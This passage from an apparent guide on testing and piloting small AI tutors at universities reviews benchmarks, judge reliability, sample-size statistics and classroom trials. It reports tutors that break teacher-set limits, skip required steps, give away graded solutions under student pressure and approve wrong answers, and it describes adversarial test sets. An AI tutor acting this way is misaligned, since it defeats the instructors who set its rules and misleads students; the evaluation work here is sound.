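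Staff do not need the full log to find errors. By the rule of three, a random sample of 1,500 answers has a 95% chance of including at least one instance of a mistake that occurs in one answer in 500. A large course can produce that many answers in less than a week. The tutor could therefore save a random sample of exchanges without names and delete the rest. The sample would miss rare mistakes, so each answer also needs a button that sends only that exchange to staff when a student reports it.

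Lecturers can correct a tutor's error without knowing which students saw it. They can announce the correction to the whole course, which also reaches students who copied the explanation from a friend. Names matter mainly when a student may be in danger. The program can store the list linking student codes to names separately, open it only for alerts about such danger, and record who views it.

For an ordinary tutor, the university could reasonably delete the sampled text after about 30 days, once staff have read it, and keep only the model version, the source passages and any confirmed errors for longer. The section "Piloting and supervising the tutor" covers how staff should review the sample. For a high-risk tutor, the AI Act will require the university to keep the system's automatic event logs for at least six months. These logs need not contain every conversation in full, but the university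 should decide what goes into them before it lets the tutor grade anything.

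## Testing the tutor before students use it

Before release, the university should test the complete tutor, including the exact model file, the lecturer's instructions, retrieval and the content filter. Parts that pass on their own can fail together, for example when the search finds the worked solution to a graded exercise and the model copies it into its reply. The published tests mostly cover mathematics and science, and their results depend heavily on how the researchers graded the answers. A university can use the same methods but needs to measure the results for its own tutor.

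### Five sets of test cases

1. Course questions with known answers. The lecturer already has about 100 of these from choosing the model, and should add questions that the notes don't answer, such as a deadline that nobody has set yet.
2. Student solutions to check, half containing a typical mistake and half correct.
3. Requests for the solution to a graded exercise, from polite to insistent.
4. Sensitive questions, including legitimate ones, harmful requests and messages from students in distress.
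5. Whole conversations of five to eight turns, in which the student misunderstands a hint, changes the subject or keeps pushing for the answer.

Testers can easily leave the correct solutions out of the second set. *MisconceptDialogue* (Lee, Woo and colleagues, 2026) tested five open-weight models with 7 to 14 billion parameters on 2,262 pieces of student work, three quarters of them correct. The models recognised 44% of the correct work as correct when given only the student's last message, but only 20% when given the whole conversation. The share of mistakes they caught rose from 57% to 79%, but only because they were more likely to call any work wrong. This would have looked like an improvement in a test containing only wrong solutions.

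A tutor can also notice a mistake without identifying its cause. Lee and colleagues asked the same models to identify which of 55 common algebra misconceptions caused an error. The best, Qwen3.5 9B, was right 54.5% of the time. Mistral 7B, which had been best at distinguishing mistakes from correct work, never got above 25.5%. The lecturer should therefore record separately whether the tutor noticed the mistake and whether it identified the cause.

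One way to evaluate a tutor over whole conversations is to test a simulated student before and after the lesson. Shi, Liang and Xu (2025), in *EducationQ*, had 14 models teach Llama 3.1 70B for five rounds per question without seeing the answer options. On 198 hard science questions, lessons from the 12-billion-parameter Mistral Nemo raised the student's score by 4.6 percentage points. By their figures, it corrected 17 answers but spoiled 8 that had been right, which the average gain alone would not show. Llama 3.1 70B, teaching a copy of itself, corrected 34 and spoiled 9. But a simulated student already has most of the knowledge it needs, so these gains don't predict how much a beginner would learn.

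### Eleven kinds of harm

A tutor can do damage without saying anything false. *SAFETUTORS* (Hazra, Ghuku and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a student who has to solve 3x + 5 = 20 and asks, "Is x = 2?" A good tutor asks the student to put 2 into the equation, which gives 11. A harmful one replies that x is 5 and writes out every step, which is correct and clear but leaves the student nothing to do.

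The SafeTutors benchmark, published in March 2026, sorts tutoring failures into 11 kinds. It contains 3,135 single questions and 2,820 conversations in mathematics, physics and chemistry. In one of the single questions, a student asks for the steps to make PVC, without any explanation. The conversations last five to eight turns and put the tutor under growing pressure. In one, a student working on a problem about the price of socks first asks for an explanation, but by the fourth message just wants the answer.

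The researchers tested ten open-weight models from 2023 and 2024, with 3.8 to 72 billion parameters, and OpenAI's GPT-5-mini. Three other models voted on whether each reply or conversation showed the harm being tested for. The table gives the results for Qwen2.5 7B, averaged over the three subjects.

| Kind of harm | What the tutor does | Single questions (%) | Conversations (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
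| Cognitive | Does the thinking for the student | 74 | 95 |
| Epistemic | States a rule without its source or its limits | 77 | 72 |
| Metacognitive | Corrects work before the student has checked it | 74 | 96 |
| Motivational | Makes getting the answer more attractive than understanding it | 72 | 95 |
| Developmental and equity | Pitches the explanation too high or too low | 53 | 69 |
| Instructional | Departs from the aims or methods of the course | 68 | 92 |
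| Behavioural | Completes required work for the student | 81 | 93 |
| Integrity | Writes text that the student could hand in as their own | 74 | 87 |
| Informational | Gives false or misleading information | 59 | 13 |
| Reflective | Presents one view as settled | 78 | 88 |
| Relationship | Makes the student depend on the tutor | 14 | 89 |

### From single questions to conversations

Harm to the relationship between tutor and student rose more than any other kind, from 17.7% of single replies to 77.8% of conversations across the models. Part of the increase comes from counting a conversation as harmful if the tutor fails at any point in it. If each reply independently had a 17.7% chance of failing, 62% of five-turn conversations and 79% of eight-turn ones would contain at least one failure. The result therefore doesn't prove that tutors get worse as a conversation goes on. Either way, a tutor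 that seems safe in five replies out of six will still fail in most long conversations, and a test made of single questions would miss that.

False information instead fell, from 60.5% of single replies to 11.9% of conversations. Hazra and colleagues suggest that the earlier messages help the model stay factual. But a conversation gives the model five to eight chances to say something false, so such a large fall is suspicious. The grading instructions also differed. For single questions, the judges could also mark a reply as harmful for failing to ask diagnostic questions, giving the answer without guidance or including too much detail. This can't be the full explanation, because judges using the same instructions marked only 17.7% of replies for relationship harm. Still, 60.5% is clearly not the share of replies that contained a false statement, and a lecturer who wants that figure has to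 check answers against the course.

### Whether a larger model helps

Hazra and colleagues conclude that size doesn't reliably make a tutor safer. They compared the 7- and 72-billion-parameter versions of Qwen2.5 on each kind of harm in each subject, which made 33 comparisons. With single questions, they report that the larger model did better on only 17, but by their published harm rates it did better on 22, worse on 10 and tied on one. In conversation, the larger model did better on 32 and tied on one.

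Their conclusion is better supported across the whole Qwen2.5 family. In conversation, the 14-billion-parameter model did better than the 32-billion model on 30 of the 33 comparisons. Against the 72-billion model, it did better on 16, worse on 16 and the same on one. The next table shows averages over the three subjects for two kinds of harm.

| Model | False information, single questions (%) | False information, conversations (%) | Relationship harm, single questions (%) | Relationship harm, conversations (%) |
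|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3 3.8B | 68 | 12 | 16 | 73 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 59 | 13 | 14 | 89 |
| Llama 3 8B | 76 | 31 | 23 | 76 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 47 | 7 | 15 | 69 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 43 | 7 | 14 | 90 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 40 | 4 | 17 | 74 |
| GPT-5-mini | 8 | 3 | 15 | 91 |

Larger Qwen models gave false information less often, which fits their greater knowledge. But they were not consistently less likely to make the student depend on them, and in conversation GPT-5-mini encouraged dependence about as often as the worst open model in the table. A university that replaces a 7-billion-parameter tutor with a bigger one can expect fewer errors, but it should repeat the conversation tests. The choice among small models also matters, since Llama 3 8B gave false information in 31% of conversations and Phi-3, with half as many parameters, did so in 12%.

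### Questions written to provoke failure

These rates come from questions that models wrote to provoke a particular failure in the tutor. Another model then removed the questions that seemed too unlikely to provoke it. The benchmark therefore measures how a tutor behaves under pressure, which some students will certainly apply, rather than in ordinary use, where these rates would be alarming. It is more useful for comparing two versions of a tutor than for estimating how many students will be harmed.

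The student's messages were also fixed in advance. In the sock problem, the student demands the answer in the fourth message even if the tutor's third reply was a hint that would have let a real student finish. The benchmark's learning scores, 5.5% to 13.1%, have the same weakness because these students can't respond to good teaching.

People can also disagree about what counts as harm. Writing out the solution to 3x + 5 = 20 is bad teaching in a first algebra lesson, but it is reasonable when a mechanics student needs the value of x halfway through a problem about forces. A student revising the night before an exam might sensibly want the steps for making PVC without the theory. Lecturers should test only for those of the 11 kinds of harm that matter in their course, or the tutor will lose points for doing what they want.

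The last objection is that Hazra and colleagues don't report how often the model judges agreed with the human graders. Two doctoral students with teaching experience labelled 900 replies and 300 conversations. The reported agreement of 0.76, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, seems to be between the two students.

### One set of conversations, two success rates

The grading method can change a result more than the choice of tutor. In another experiment, Lee and colleagues had their five tutors hold 2,250 conversations with a simulated student who had a particular misconception. The student then tried a new problem. A program that looked for the exact answer counted 42.1% of the conversations as successes, while a model judge that also credited paraphrases and sound reasoning counted 81.3%. The best and worst tutors were less than seven points apart under the judge.

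In 949 conversations, the judge accepted what the program had rejected. In 222 of these, the student had the right number but wrote it differently. The other 727 depended mostly on whether a good explanation should count without the expected number, which a lecturer has to decide before the test starts.

People sided with the judge. Of 100 clear conversations, three annotators accepted 88, the judge 89 and the exact-match program 52. The judge agreed with the annotators in 97 cases and the program in 60, but some agreement would happen by chance. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

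*κ* = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ)

Here *p*ₒ is the observed agreement and *p*ₑ is the agreement expected by chance. Two graders who accept 88% and 52% of answers at random would agree on 0.88 × 0.52 + 0.12 × 0.48 = 51.5% of cases, so the program's kappa is (0.60 − 0.515) / (1 − 0.515), or about 0.18. The judge's kappa is 0.85. When nearly every answer is good, a judge that approves everything has high agreement but a kappa of zero, so the lecturer should calculate both agreement and kappa.

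### The Tartu raters

The University of Tartu study behind the model comparison in "Choosing a model and a machine to run it" shows how a weak check can look convincing. Lamouille and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini to grade the teaching of all 25 models. To check its grades, they had five people grade 40 answers from four of the models, and they report a correlation of 0.967 between the average human and automated scores.

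| Model | People (out of 10) | GPT-4o-mini (out of 10) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma3 1B | 7.74 | 8.5 |
| Granite4 Tiny Hybrid | 7.04 | 7.8 |
| Mistral 7B | 6.81 | 8.0 |
| Gemma3 0.27B | 5.54 | 5.8 |

A correlation from four points is very uncertain, and the usual approximation gives a 95% interval from 0.08 to almost 1. Much of the correlation also comes from Gemma3 0.27B, which everyone found poor. People preferred Granite4 to Mistral, but GPT-4o-mini scored Mistral higher, although Lamouille and colleagues write that the two rankings matched. The judge could tell a bad tutor from a decent one, but it is unknown whether it can choose between two decent ones, which is what a lecturer usually needs.

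GPT-4o-mini also scored the models 0.75 points too high on average. A constant error wouldn't affect a ranking, but this one ranged from about 0.3 points for the weakest model to 1.2 for Mistral. A rule such as "release the tutor if it scores at least 8" would have approved Mistral, which people scored at 6.8.

The human raters also disagreed with each other, with a raw agreement of 0.21 on Krippendorff's alpha, another measure on which 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Much of the disagreement arose because some raters were stricter than others, and alpha rose to 0.52 once the researchers subtracted each rater's average score. Agreement on whether an answer suited its audience was 0.01, so those ratings were close to noise.

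Averaging several raters helps. The reliability of one rater's scores, leaving strictness aside, was 0.51. For the average of *k* raters, the standard formula gives

0.51*k* / (1 + 0.51(*k* − 1))

which is 0.76 for three raters and 0.84 for five. Three people are probably enough for most courses, provided that each of them grades every version of the tutor. If a strict colleague grades only one version, that version will look worse than it is. Clearer criteria help too. Coscia, Duwal and colleagues (2026), in *Calibrating Trustworthiness*, found that developers of a digital textbook agreed more often on the better of two replies when they could see specific measures of what might be wrong with each.

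### Grading tutors as a competition

The largest direct test of automatic grading for tutors is the BEA 2025 shared task, a competition with more than 50 teams. Kochmar, Maurya and colleagues (2025, *Findings of the BEA 2025 Shared Task on Pedagogical Ability Assessment*) gave the teams 1,547 tutor replies to students who had made a mistake in mathematics. Each team's program answered four questions about each reply with "yes", "to some extent" or "no", and the organisers compared these answers with human labels. The table shows the best result any team achieved.

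| Question about the reply | Best accuracy (%) | Accuracy of always giving the commonest label (%) | Best macro F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does it recognise the mistake? | 88.0 | 73.6 | 71.8 |
| Does it show where the mistake is? | 76.8 | 58.1 | 59.8 |
| Does it offer useful guidance? | 70.5 | 53.1 | 58.3 |
| Is it clear what to do next? | 75.6 | 49.2 | 70.9 |

Macro F1 averages the F1 scores for the three labels, so a rare label counts as much as a common one. A program that always answers "yes" to the first question is right 73.6% of the time but has a macro F1 of only 28.3. Guidance was the hardest quality to grade, and it is the one a lecturer most wants to measure. Human annotators didn't fully agree with each other, with a kappa of about 0.65.

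Most of the programs failed on one conversation, in which a student had to share 42 cookies, 63 pieces of candy and 21 brownies equally among seven people. The student correctly worked out 6, 9 and 3 each, but doubted the answer because the three numbers weren't equal. GPT-4 replied "That's correct!", but the annotators answered "no" to all four questions about its reply. A human expert told the student that the answer should be 18. Grades on a test question this ambiguous are nearly useless, so the lecturer should reword or drop it.

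The graders' accuracy also depended on which tutor they were grading. They got 42% of the labels wrong on replies from Llama 3.1 8B, but only 20% on replies from GPT-4. A grader that works well on a large model's replies may therefore do worse on a small local tutor's. The competition covered only single replies in English-language mathematics, and grading is probably harder for an essay course or a long conversation.

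### Choosing and checking a judge

How closely a model judge agrees with people varies a good deal with what it has to decide. *Large Language Models Can Explain Experts Better Than Experts Themselves* (2026) compared a model's scores with those of eight experienced mathematics tutors and found a rank correlation of 0.79 for how caring a reply was but 0.54 for how useful it was. *Micro-level AI Feedback Features and Student Responses in Consecutive LLM Tutoring Interactions* (2026) reports kappas of 0.92 to 0.95 for recognising that a student is confused, but 0.65 to 0.67 for labels such as whether a message is a follow-up question. A judge therefore needs to be checked separately on each question it is used to answer.

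Detailed instructions seem to help the judge. In *MMTutorBench* (2025), the scores of a judge with a specific list of criteria had a correlation of 0.73 with experts' scores, compared with 0.56 for an ordinary judge. For example, "Does the reply state the final value of x?" is a better question to give the judge than "Is this good tutoring?"

A small local model is the riskiest choice of judge, and giving the same score repeatedly doesn't show that the score is right. In *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability*, Tiwari (2026) had Llama 3 8B and Qwen2.5 7B grade 300 answers three times each. Llama gave the same score all three times for 97% of the answers and Qwen for 92%, but their scores had correlations of only 0.28 and 0.34 with the average scores from nine people. Llama's scores were also 23 points too high on a scale of 100. The answers came from a tiny, weak model and weren't tutoring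 replies, so a judge might do better at grading a tutor.

Somewhat larger or specially trained judges do better. *Tackling the Root of Misinformation by Teaching Laypeople about Logical Fallacies* (2026) reports at least 80% accuracy on every measure for QwQ-32B, an open-weight model that graded whole teaching dialogues. In the BEA competition, fine-tuned models with 7 and 9 billion parameters won the contests on guidance and on next steps. *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (2026) cites evidence that judges can favour their own writing. It also cites a study in which several small judges from different model families matched human raters better than one large judge did. The judge should at least come from a different developer than the tutor.

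Before release, the university can use the strongest model available to judge the tutor's test conversations, even if that model is hosted elsewhere, provided that staff wrote all the test messages and the retrieved notes contain nothing confidential. Those conversations include no student data. Once students use the tutor, sending their conversations to an outside judge raises the privacy problems described in "Protecting student data and meeting legal duties".

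Whichever judge the university picks, people should first grade a sample without seeing its verdicts. *Teaching Students to Question the Machine* (2026) describes a sensible procedure in which people graded about 10% of the material, and the model graded the rest only after its agreement with them reached a level set in advance. In a small test, 10% may contain hardly any failures, so the sample should include extra conversations in which the tutor is known to have failed.

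Even a good judge can't measure a rare failure on its own, for the same reason that most filter alerts are false. If a tutor gives away the solution in 2% of conversations, a judge that correctly classifies 90% of both good and bad conversations will flag 11.6% of all conversations, most of them good. Someone should therefore read every conversation the judge flags and some of those it passes.

### How many conversations to test

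If a tutor passes all *n* test cases, the lecturer can be 95% confident that its failure rate is below about 3/*n* (the rule of three). But a test that allows no failures often rejects good tutors. A tutor that fails in 1% of conversations has only a 55% chance of getting through 59 without a failure. A longer test that permits one or two failures rejects fewer good tutors. The table shows how many cases a tutor needs to pass for the lecturer to have the same confidence that its failure rate is below a given limit.

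| Failure rate to rule out | Cases needed with no failures | With one failure | With two failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 46 | 61 |
| 5% | 59 | 93 | 124 |
| 2% | 149 | 236 | 313 |
| 1% | 299 | 473 | 628 |

If a test has 124 cases and allows up to two failures, a tutor that fails 1% of the time has an 87% chance of passing, and one that fails 2% of the time has a 55% chance. Tests before release can find common failures but not rare ones, because ruling out a failure rate of one in 1,000 would take about 3,000 conversations without a failure, which is more than most departments can read.

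These numbers assume that the cases are independent. Six conversations about the same exercise tend to go well or badly together. Lee and colleagues found a correlation of about 0.21 between results on the same problem. If a lecturer tests ten exercises six times each and the same figure applies, the 60 conversations are worth about

60 / (1 + 5 × 0.21) ≈ 29

independent ones, which is enough to rule out only 10%. Thirty exercises with two conversations each would be worth about 50. Writing new exercises is therefore a better use of time than repeating old ones.

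Comparing two tutors takes more cases than checking one against a limit. With 530 conversations for each version, Lee and colleagues had an 80% chance of detecting a difference of seven percentage points, but only a 56% chance for five points. A lecturer who tries two sets of instructions on 60 conversations each will notice only a large improvement.

### Release criteria

No study establishes how safe a university tutor has to be. The limits below are a proposal for an ordinary introductory course, and a lecturer can change them, but only before the test results are available.

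| Failure | Rate to rule out | Cases | Failures allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| False answer to a course question | 5% | 124 | 2 |
| Invented deadline or course rule | 5% | 59 | 0 |
| Correct work called wrong | 10% | 61 | 2 |
| Mistake approved as correct | 10% | 61 | 2 |
| Solution to a graded exercise given away in a conversation | 10% | 61 | 2 |
| Legitimate sensitive question refused | 10% | 61 | 2 |
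| Clear message about self-harm without the support text | 5% | 59 | 0 |

One person could read all 486 cases in about 12 hours, allowing one minute for each single reply and five minutes for each conversation. Three raters would need about 36 hours in total, though second and third opinions matter mainly for the checks on student work.

The limit on false answers is strict because students can't easily spot them. In a calculus course, where students can check many results themselves, a limit of 10% might be acceptable. The lecturer should also set a minimum share of correct answers, because otherwise a tutor that declines every question would pass.

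The tutor shouldn't invent a deadline even once in the test. The program can prevent this by refusing to answer when no passage gives the date, so an invented deadline points to a fixable fault. The same applies to the support text. The set of 50 messages proposed in "Handling inappropriate content and students in distress" needs more clear cases to reach 59. The lecturer should report the results for messages with faint signs of distress to the counselling service instead of using them to decide whether the tutor passes.

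For harmful requests, the best standard is the originally downloaded model, as described in "Training the model to teach, and checking its safeguards afterwards". A fixed limit would depend too much on how hard the requests are.

The limit on giving away solutions is looser because a determined student can get the answer from a public chatbot anyway. Many small models will still fail to meet it. The fine-tuned debugging tutor from "Training the model to teach, and checking its safeguards afterwards" gave away solutions in 12.6% of conversations, and would have about a 1% chance of passing. If no model passes, the university can restrict the tutor to ungraded practice, or have the program recognise the text of graded exercises and point the student to the relevant notes. Either is better than raising the limit after seeing the result.

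If the tutor fails, the lecturer should change it and then test it on new cases. Adjusting the instructions until the tutor passes the old cases may not improve its answers on other exercises. Repeated attempts also make a lucky pass more likely. A tutor that fails in 5% of cases has about a 5% chance of passing 59 in a row, but a 22% chance of doing so at least once in five attempts with new cases. The lecturer should therefore write a final set of cases at the start, keep it from whoever adjusts the tutor, and use it only once.

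## Piloting and supervising the tutor

A tutor that has passed its release tests will still give some false answers, because a few hundred test cases can't reveal rare failures. The first course that uses the tutor is therefore also a trial, and staff need a way to find and correct errors during the course.

### Small tutors in real courses

*Integrating Small Language Models with Retrieval-Augmented Generation in Computing Education* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a tutor at the University of Toronto that runs on a small, locally hosted model. More than 250 computing students asked it nearly 2,000 questions, an average of fewer than eight each. The researchers evaluated data privacy, how well the system handled many students, and whether running it locally was practical. They argue that a tutor with retrieval can't have high accuracy, short inputs and fast answers all at once,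 so a lecturer has to give up one.

Researchers at Soroti University in Uganda built a tutor for old Windows computers without internet access (Walusimbi, Oguti and colleagues, 2026, *Offline-First LLM Architecture for Adaptive Learning in Low-Connectivity Environments*). At startup, the program checks the computer's memory and processor and chooses one of three models. The weakest machines run TinyLlama, which has 1.1 billion parameters and needs 2 to 3 GB of memory. More powerful ones run the 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 or Mistral 7B.

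The pilot involved 120 students and 9 instructors from secondary schools and universities. Typical answers took 1 to 3 seconds, and the slowest took about 43. Most participants were satisfied, and low ratings came mainly from people who had waited a long time. Some of the feedback seems to have come from exhibitions, where visitors may try a program for only a few minutes.

Walusimbi and colleagues didn't measure accuracy or learning, so the pilot can't show whether students with the oldest computers got more false answers. Satisfaction is a poor substitute for these measurements, because TinyLlama gives false answers as quickly as true ones. The researchers intend TinyLlama for simple questions, but students with old laptops will also ask it hard ones.

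*EDUHints* (Wolff, Weiss and colleagues, 2025) describes a more cautious approach, in which a small local model drafts hints for cybersecurity exercises and an instructor reviews each one before the student sees it. The researchers tested the system in class and collected comments from 15 students in three short surveys, which is too little evidence to show how many bad hints the instructor stopped.

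Reviewing 2,000 answers at one minute each would take about 33 hours, or just over three hours a week in a ten-week course. The delay is a bigger problem, because a student who gets stuck at 11 p.m. has to wait until the instructor is next online. In the British school trial in *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students*, human tutors avoided this delay by supervising the AI's messages live. Pupils learned about as much in these sessions as with a human tutor, and clearly more than from prewritten hints. However, live supervision requires a tutor online for every session, and a university that can provide this has less need for an automated tutor.

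### Errors in logged conversations

Staff who read the conversations in pilots found many errors. The University of Wollongong tested SmartTest, a chatbot that gives law students feedback on practice questions. When the questions posed a legal problem, 40% to 54% of conversations contained at least one piece of wrong or misleading feedback. After the researchers switched to much simpler short-answer questions, the figure fell to between 6% and 27%. A lecturer whose tutor does badly in a pilot can therefore try it on an easier task before abandoning it.

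*EduWild* (Liu, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) provides the broadest evidence, drawn from 900 conversations between real users, mostly students, and 35 chatbots that university teachers had set up with written instructions. Nearly all the chatbots ran on large Claude or GPT models. The table shows some of the chatbots' failures.

| Failure | Conversations (%) |
|---|---|
| Skipped a step that the teacher required | 53.8 |
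| Didn't explain its role at the start | 33.4 |
| Gave too much information at once | 27.1 |
| Broke a limit set by the teacher | 16.6 |
| Stated something incorrect | 10.1 |
| Gave the answer too early | 8.6 |

A reviewer who checks only facts would miss most of these problems. The reviewer needs the whole conversation and the teacher's instructions to see that a chatbot skipped a step.

A model judge, GPT-5.6 Sol, labelled most of the conversations. It agreed closely with two researchers on 45 conversations that they had also labelled (kappa = 0.85). But that kappa covers 29 kinds of failure together, and if 10% of conversations contained a false statement, only four or five of the 45 would. The check is therefore weak evidence of how well the judge spots false statements.

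A pilot can also check for a known weakness, that the tutor may accept wrong answers. Steffens, Boddeti and colleagues (2026), in *WIP*, fine-tuned Qwen2.5 7B to teach thermodynamics by asking questions. In one test, hot water cooled from 90°C to 50°C, and a simulated student gave the temperature drop as 70 degrees instead of 40. The tutor replied "Good!" and moved on. For their classroom pilot, the researchers plan to have two people independently grade a sample of de-identified logs. They will also track how often the tutor gives away answers and how often it recognises wrong ones.

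### Whether students notice

Students can't be relied on to catch a tutor's mistakes. In *Can Learners Navigate Imperfect Generative Pedagogical Chatbots?*, Li, Song and colleagues (2025) planted factual errors in a chatbot that taught introductory statistics. The 177 participants had an online textbook and a search engine. Every answer had a button for reporting problems, and participants were offered a small payment for using it. They still had only about a 15% chance of reporting an error, according to Stevens News' *Can Generative Chatbots that Err be Trusted Teachers?* (2025).

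Participants who encountered the errors also did much worse, solving 25% to 30% of the practice problems correctly, compared with 60% to 66% in the group whose chatbot made none. The study was not fully randomised, but a gap this large is unlikely to come only from differences between the groups.

Many participants checked an answer only if it conflicted with what they already believed, which doesn't help a beginner who has no view yet. Non-native English speakers and people with little experience of chatbots reported fewer errors, so a university with many international students should expect even fewer useful reports. The errors did more harm to women and to participants who knew little statistics.

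Students do much better when someone asks them to judge a particular answer. In *Evaluating Engineering Students' Detection of Hallucinations in Large Language Model Solutions* (Deutsch and Oca, 2026), 38 engineering students judged four GPT-5.1 solutions to basic physics questions. Two of the solutions were wrong, and the students rejected these 92% of the time, but they also rejected 21% of the correct ones. Students who used AI more frequently were less accurate. The participants knew that each solution might be wrong and had taken or were taking a relevant course, whereas a student asking a tutor for help usually wants to get on with the exercise.

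Even students who notice a mistake may not report it. The computing students in *Can a Robot Really Care About Me?* (2026) usually explained mistakes away, especially if the tutor corrected itself. One student, whose AI tutor had accepted a wrong answer, called the mistake "expected". Others may blame the exercise or themselves. In *How Do Programming Students Use Generative AI?* (2025), a student received repeated failed fixes for a faulty program from GPT-3.5, and then a reply that the code had no errors. The student closed the session and left the experiment.

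*When LLMs Hallucinate*, by Steinbach, Bhandari and colleagues, reports an experiment that seems to contradict this. It randomly assigned 252 learners to mathematics feedback that was always right, wrong half the time or always wrong, or to no feedback. Learners improved significantly with feedback that was always right and with feedback that was always wrong. The researchers suggest that learners whose feedback was always wrong noticed the errors and thought harder, and these learners did spend more time and report more confusion. The tests before and after the feedback used identical questions, so practice may explain part of the gains. The planted errors in the statistics experiment are a better guide to a tutor that is wrong once in 50 answers, because such a tutor gives students little reason to become suspicious.

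### Warnings and shorter answers

A standard warning that the tutor can make mistakes probably won't solve the problem. Nagashima, Hladký and Rief (2026), in *Warning About AI Fallibility Increases Help-Seeking in an Intelligent Tutoring System*, tested one with 252 pupils at a school in Tokyo. The warning told pupils to think critically about the tutor's guidance. All the pupils used the same algebra tutor, whose prewritten hints contained no errors. Those who received the warning requested more hints (1.09 per step, compared with 0.75 for the others) but made about as many mistakes.

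Changing the answers themselves may help more. In *Supporting Learners' Use of Imperfect Generative Pedagogical Chatbots*, Li, Song and colleagues (2026) found that shorter answers helped learners detect errors of logic, though learners still didn't consult other sources more often. When the chatbot expressed uncertainty in every answer, learners adopted fewer wrong answers, but the effects on learning were mixed. Expressing uncertainty every time also doesn't help students tell which answers are less reliable.

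Tiffany Li, who led both studies, suggests introducing a chatbot only once students have learned the basics. A small model complicates this, because it is most accurate on introductory topics, which students study when they are least able to check its answers. A reasonable compromise is to open the tutor in the third or fourth week and limit it to topics the lecturer has already taught.

### The University of Maryland trial

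A tutor can also harm learning without making mistakes, for example if students use it instead of doing coursework. *Same researcher, opposite results* (Barshay, 2026) describes a study of an assistant that the University of Maryland built to answer from course materials. Before offering it to all 40,000 students, the university's provost asked researchers to study it. They randomly assigned 15 of 30 instructors to add it to their courses in the fall of 2025.

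*The Effects of Access to a Course-Integrated AI Tutor on Student Performance* (Liu, Sweet and colleagues, 2026) analysed results for 2,379 students. Final grades were 0.37 standard deviations lower in sections with the AI tutor than in sections of the same course without it. A drop of that size would move a median student to about the 36th percentile. Participation in online activities such as quizzes, discussions and assignment submissions was 0.90 standard deviations lower. Across all courses, grades were 0.29 standard deviations lower, but this result is only weakly significant. The estimated loss for students who were the first in their family to attend university was more than twice that for other students.

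The researchers suggest that the assistant displaced other learning. About 74% of requests were for information, explanations or solutions, and only 0.7% were for feedback on the student's own work. Users were also more likely than nonusers in the same classes to say they asked their instructors fewer questions.

But few students used it. Bartanen (2026), in *AI tutoring lowers student performance and engagement. Or does it?*, points out that only about 15% of students with access ever opened the assistant, and about 40% of those had a single session. If the whole effect came from users, and the same share used it in the matched sections, their grades would have had to fall by

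0.37 / 0.15 ≈ 2.5 standard deviations,

which would take an average student almost to the bottom of the class. For participation, the figure would be six standard deviations. Neither is believable.

The effect must therefore have reached students who never opened the assistant, or come at least partly from differences between the instructors. Students may have taken an official assistant as permission to use ChatGPT, for example. But 30 instructors is a small sample for a randomised study, and they set the grades and online activities themselves. If a few instructors in the AI group happened to grade more strictly or assign fewer quizzes, the assistant would look harmful. It also isn't clear why *AI, AI Everywhere, and Not a Chance to Think* (Clark, Engelberg and colleagues, 2026), written by the university's own IT staff, describes a study with more than 40 instructors, rather than 30, and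 3,000 students. If instructors dropped out after the random assignment, the two groups may no longer have been comparable.

The result only partly applies to small local tutors. The assistant ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o, a much larger model, and answered directly by default. At the end of the term, only two instructors had it in tutor mode, which guides students towards the answer. A small tutor that gives hints would be less useful for skipping work, though it would probably make more factual errors. An offline tutor at a college without online quizzes also has less to displace. But a student who asks a 4-billion-parameter tutor to summarise the reading may skip the reading just as easily, so a pilot should track participation as well as errors.

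### University trials that found gains

Trials with more structured use have had better results. At the University of Wisconsin–La Crosse, economists tested Macro Buddy, a version of ChatGPT that asks guiding questions, in a macroeconomics course with 140 students. In *We designed an AI tutor that helps college students reason* (AM 590 The Answer), the economists report that students who used it alongside discussion with classmates earned higher exam scores than students who worked alone. Some or all of the gain could have come from the discussion.

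A physics trial at Harvard also found gains, even though the comparison group attended an active-learning class. Potkalitsky explains in *What Are We Buying When We Buy an AI Tutor?* that this tutor had the correct solutions in advance, gave help one step at a time and made students attempt the work first. Students took a test on the same material soon afterwards. KQED reports that the researchers scheduled the sessions and supervised them over Zoom, so the trial doesn't show how often students would have used the tutor on their own.

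*How Unrestricted AI Tutoring Enhances Student Learning* (190researchblog) summarises a laboratory experiment in which 334 students prepared for an economics test. Students with a GPT-4 tutor learned more than those with only the textbook, and the tutor didn't reduce their reading effort. Students in a laboratory have no lectures or quizzes to skip, so the experiment couldn't show whether a tutor would lead them to skip any.

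None of these trials used a small local model. The Harvard design should still suit one, because a tutor given the correct solution needs less knowledge of its own. However, the tutor may reveal the solution.

### Planning a pilot

A sensible pilot starts with one course, a lecturer who wants the tutor, and a plan for getting students to use it. Stanford SCALE's *When Does AI Help Most With Tutoring?* reports that many students don't engage with AI tutors, and that human oversight improves engagement but not achievement. Each week, the lecturer could set an ungraded exercise for students to complete with the tutor, then a similar one without it to measure what they can do on their own.

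One course is usually too small to measure the effect on exam results. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of *d* standard deviations, a comparison needs about

*n* ≈ 16 / *d*²

students in each group. For a difference of 0.2 standard deviations, that is 400 in each. A course with 250 students could reliably detect only differences of about 0.36, and fewer still if the university assigns whole sections instead of individual students. A pilot that finds no difference in exam results has therefore not shown that the tutor is harmless. Comparing the results with last year's costs less, but the students and the exam will have changed too.

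### Forty false answers

If a course like Toronto's produces 2,000 questions in ten weeks and 2% of the answers are false, students receive 40 false answers, or four among the 200 answers in an average week. The 2% is an assumption, but not a pessimistic one. In *EduWild*, 10.1% of conversations contained a false statement. At three or four replies per conversation, that is about 3% per reply, and those chatbots mostly ran on large models.

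Each week, someone reads 50 answers chosen at random. The expected number of false answers among them is

50 × 0.02 = 1

so over ten weeks the review would find about 10 of the 40 and miss 30. In any one week there is about a 31% chance that the sample contains none of the four. If the course were busier and produced all 2,000 answers in one week, the same review would still find one on average and miss 39.

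Student reports add a little. If each false answer has a 15% chance of drawing a report, as in the statistics experiment, and a separate 25% chance of being in the sample, the chance that staff learn of it is

1 − 0.85 × 0.75 ≈ 36%

or 14 to 15 of the 40. Without payment, students will probably report fewer.

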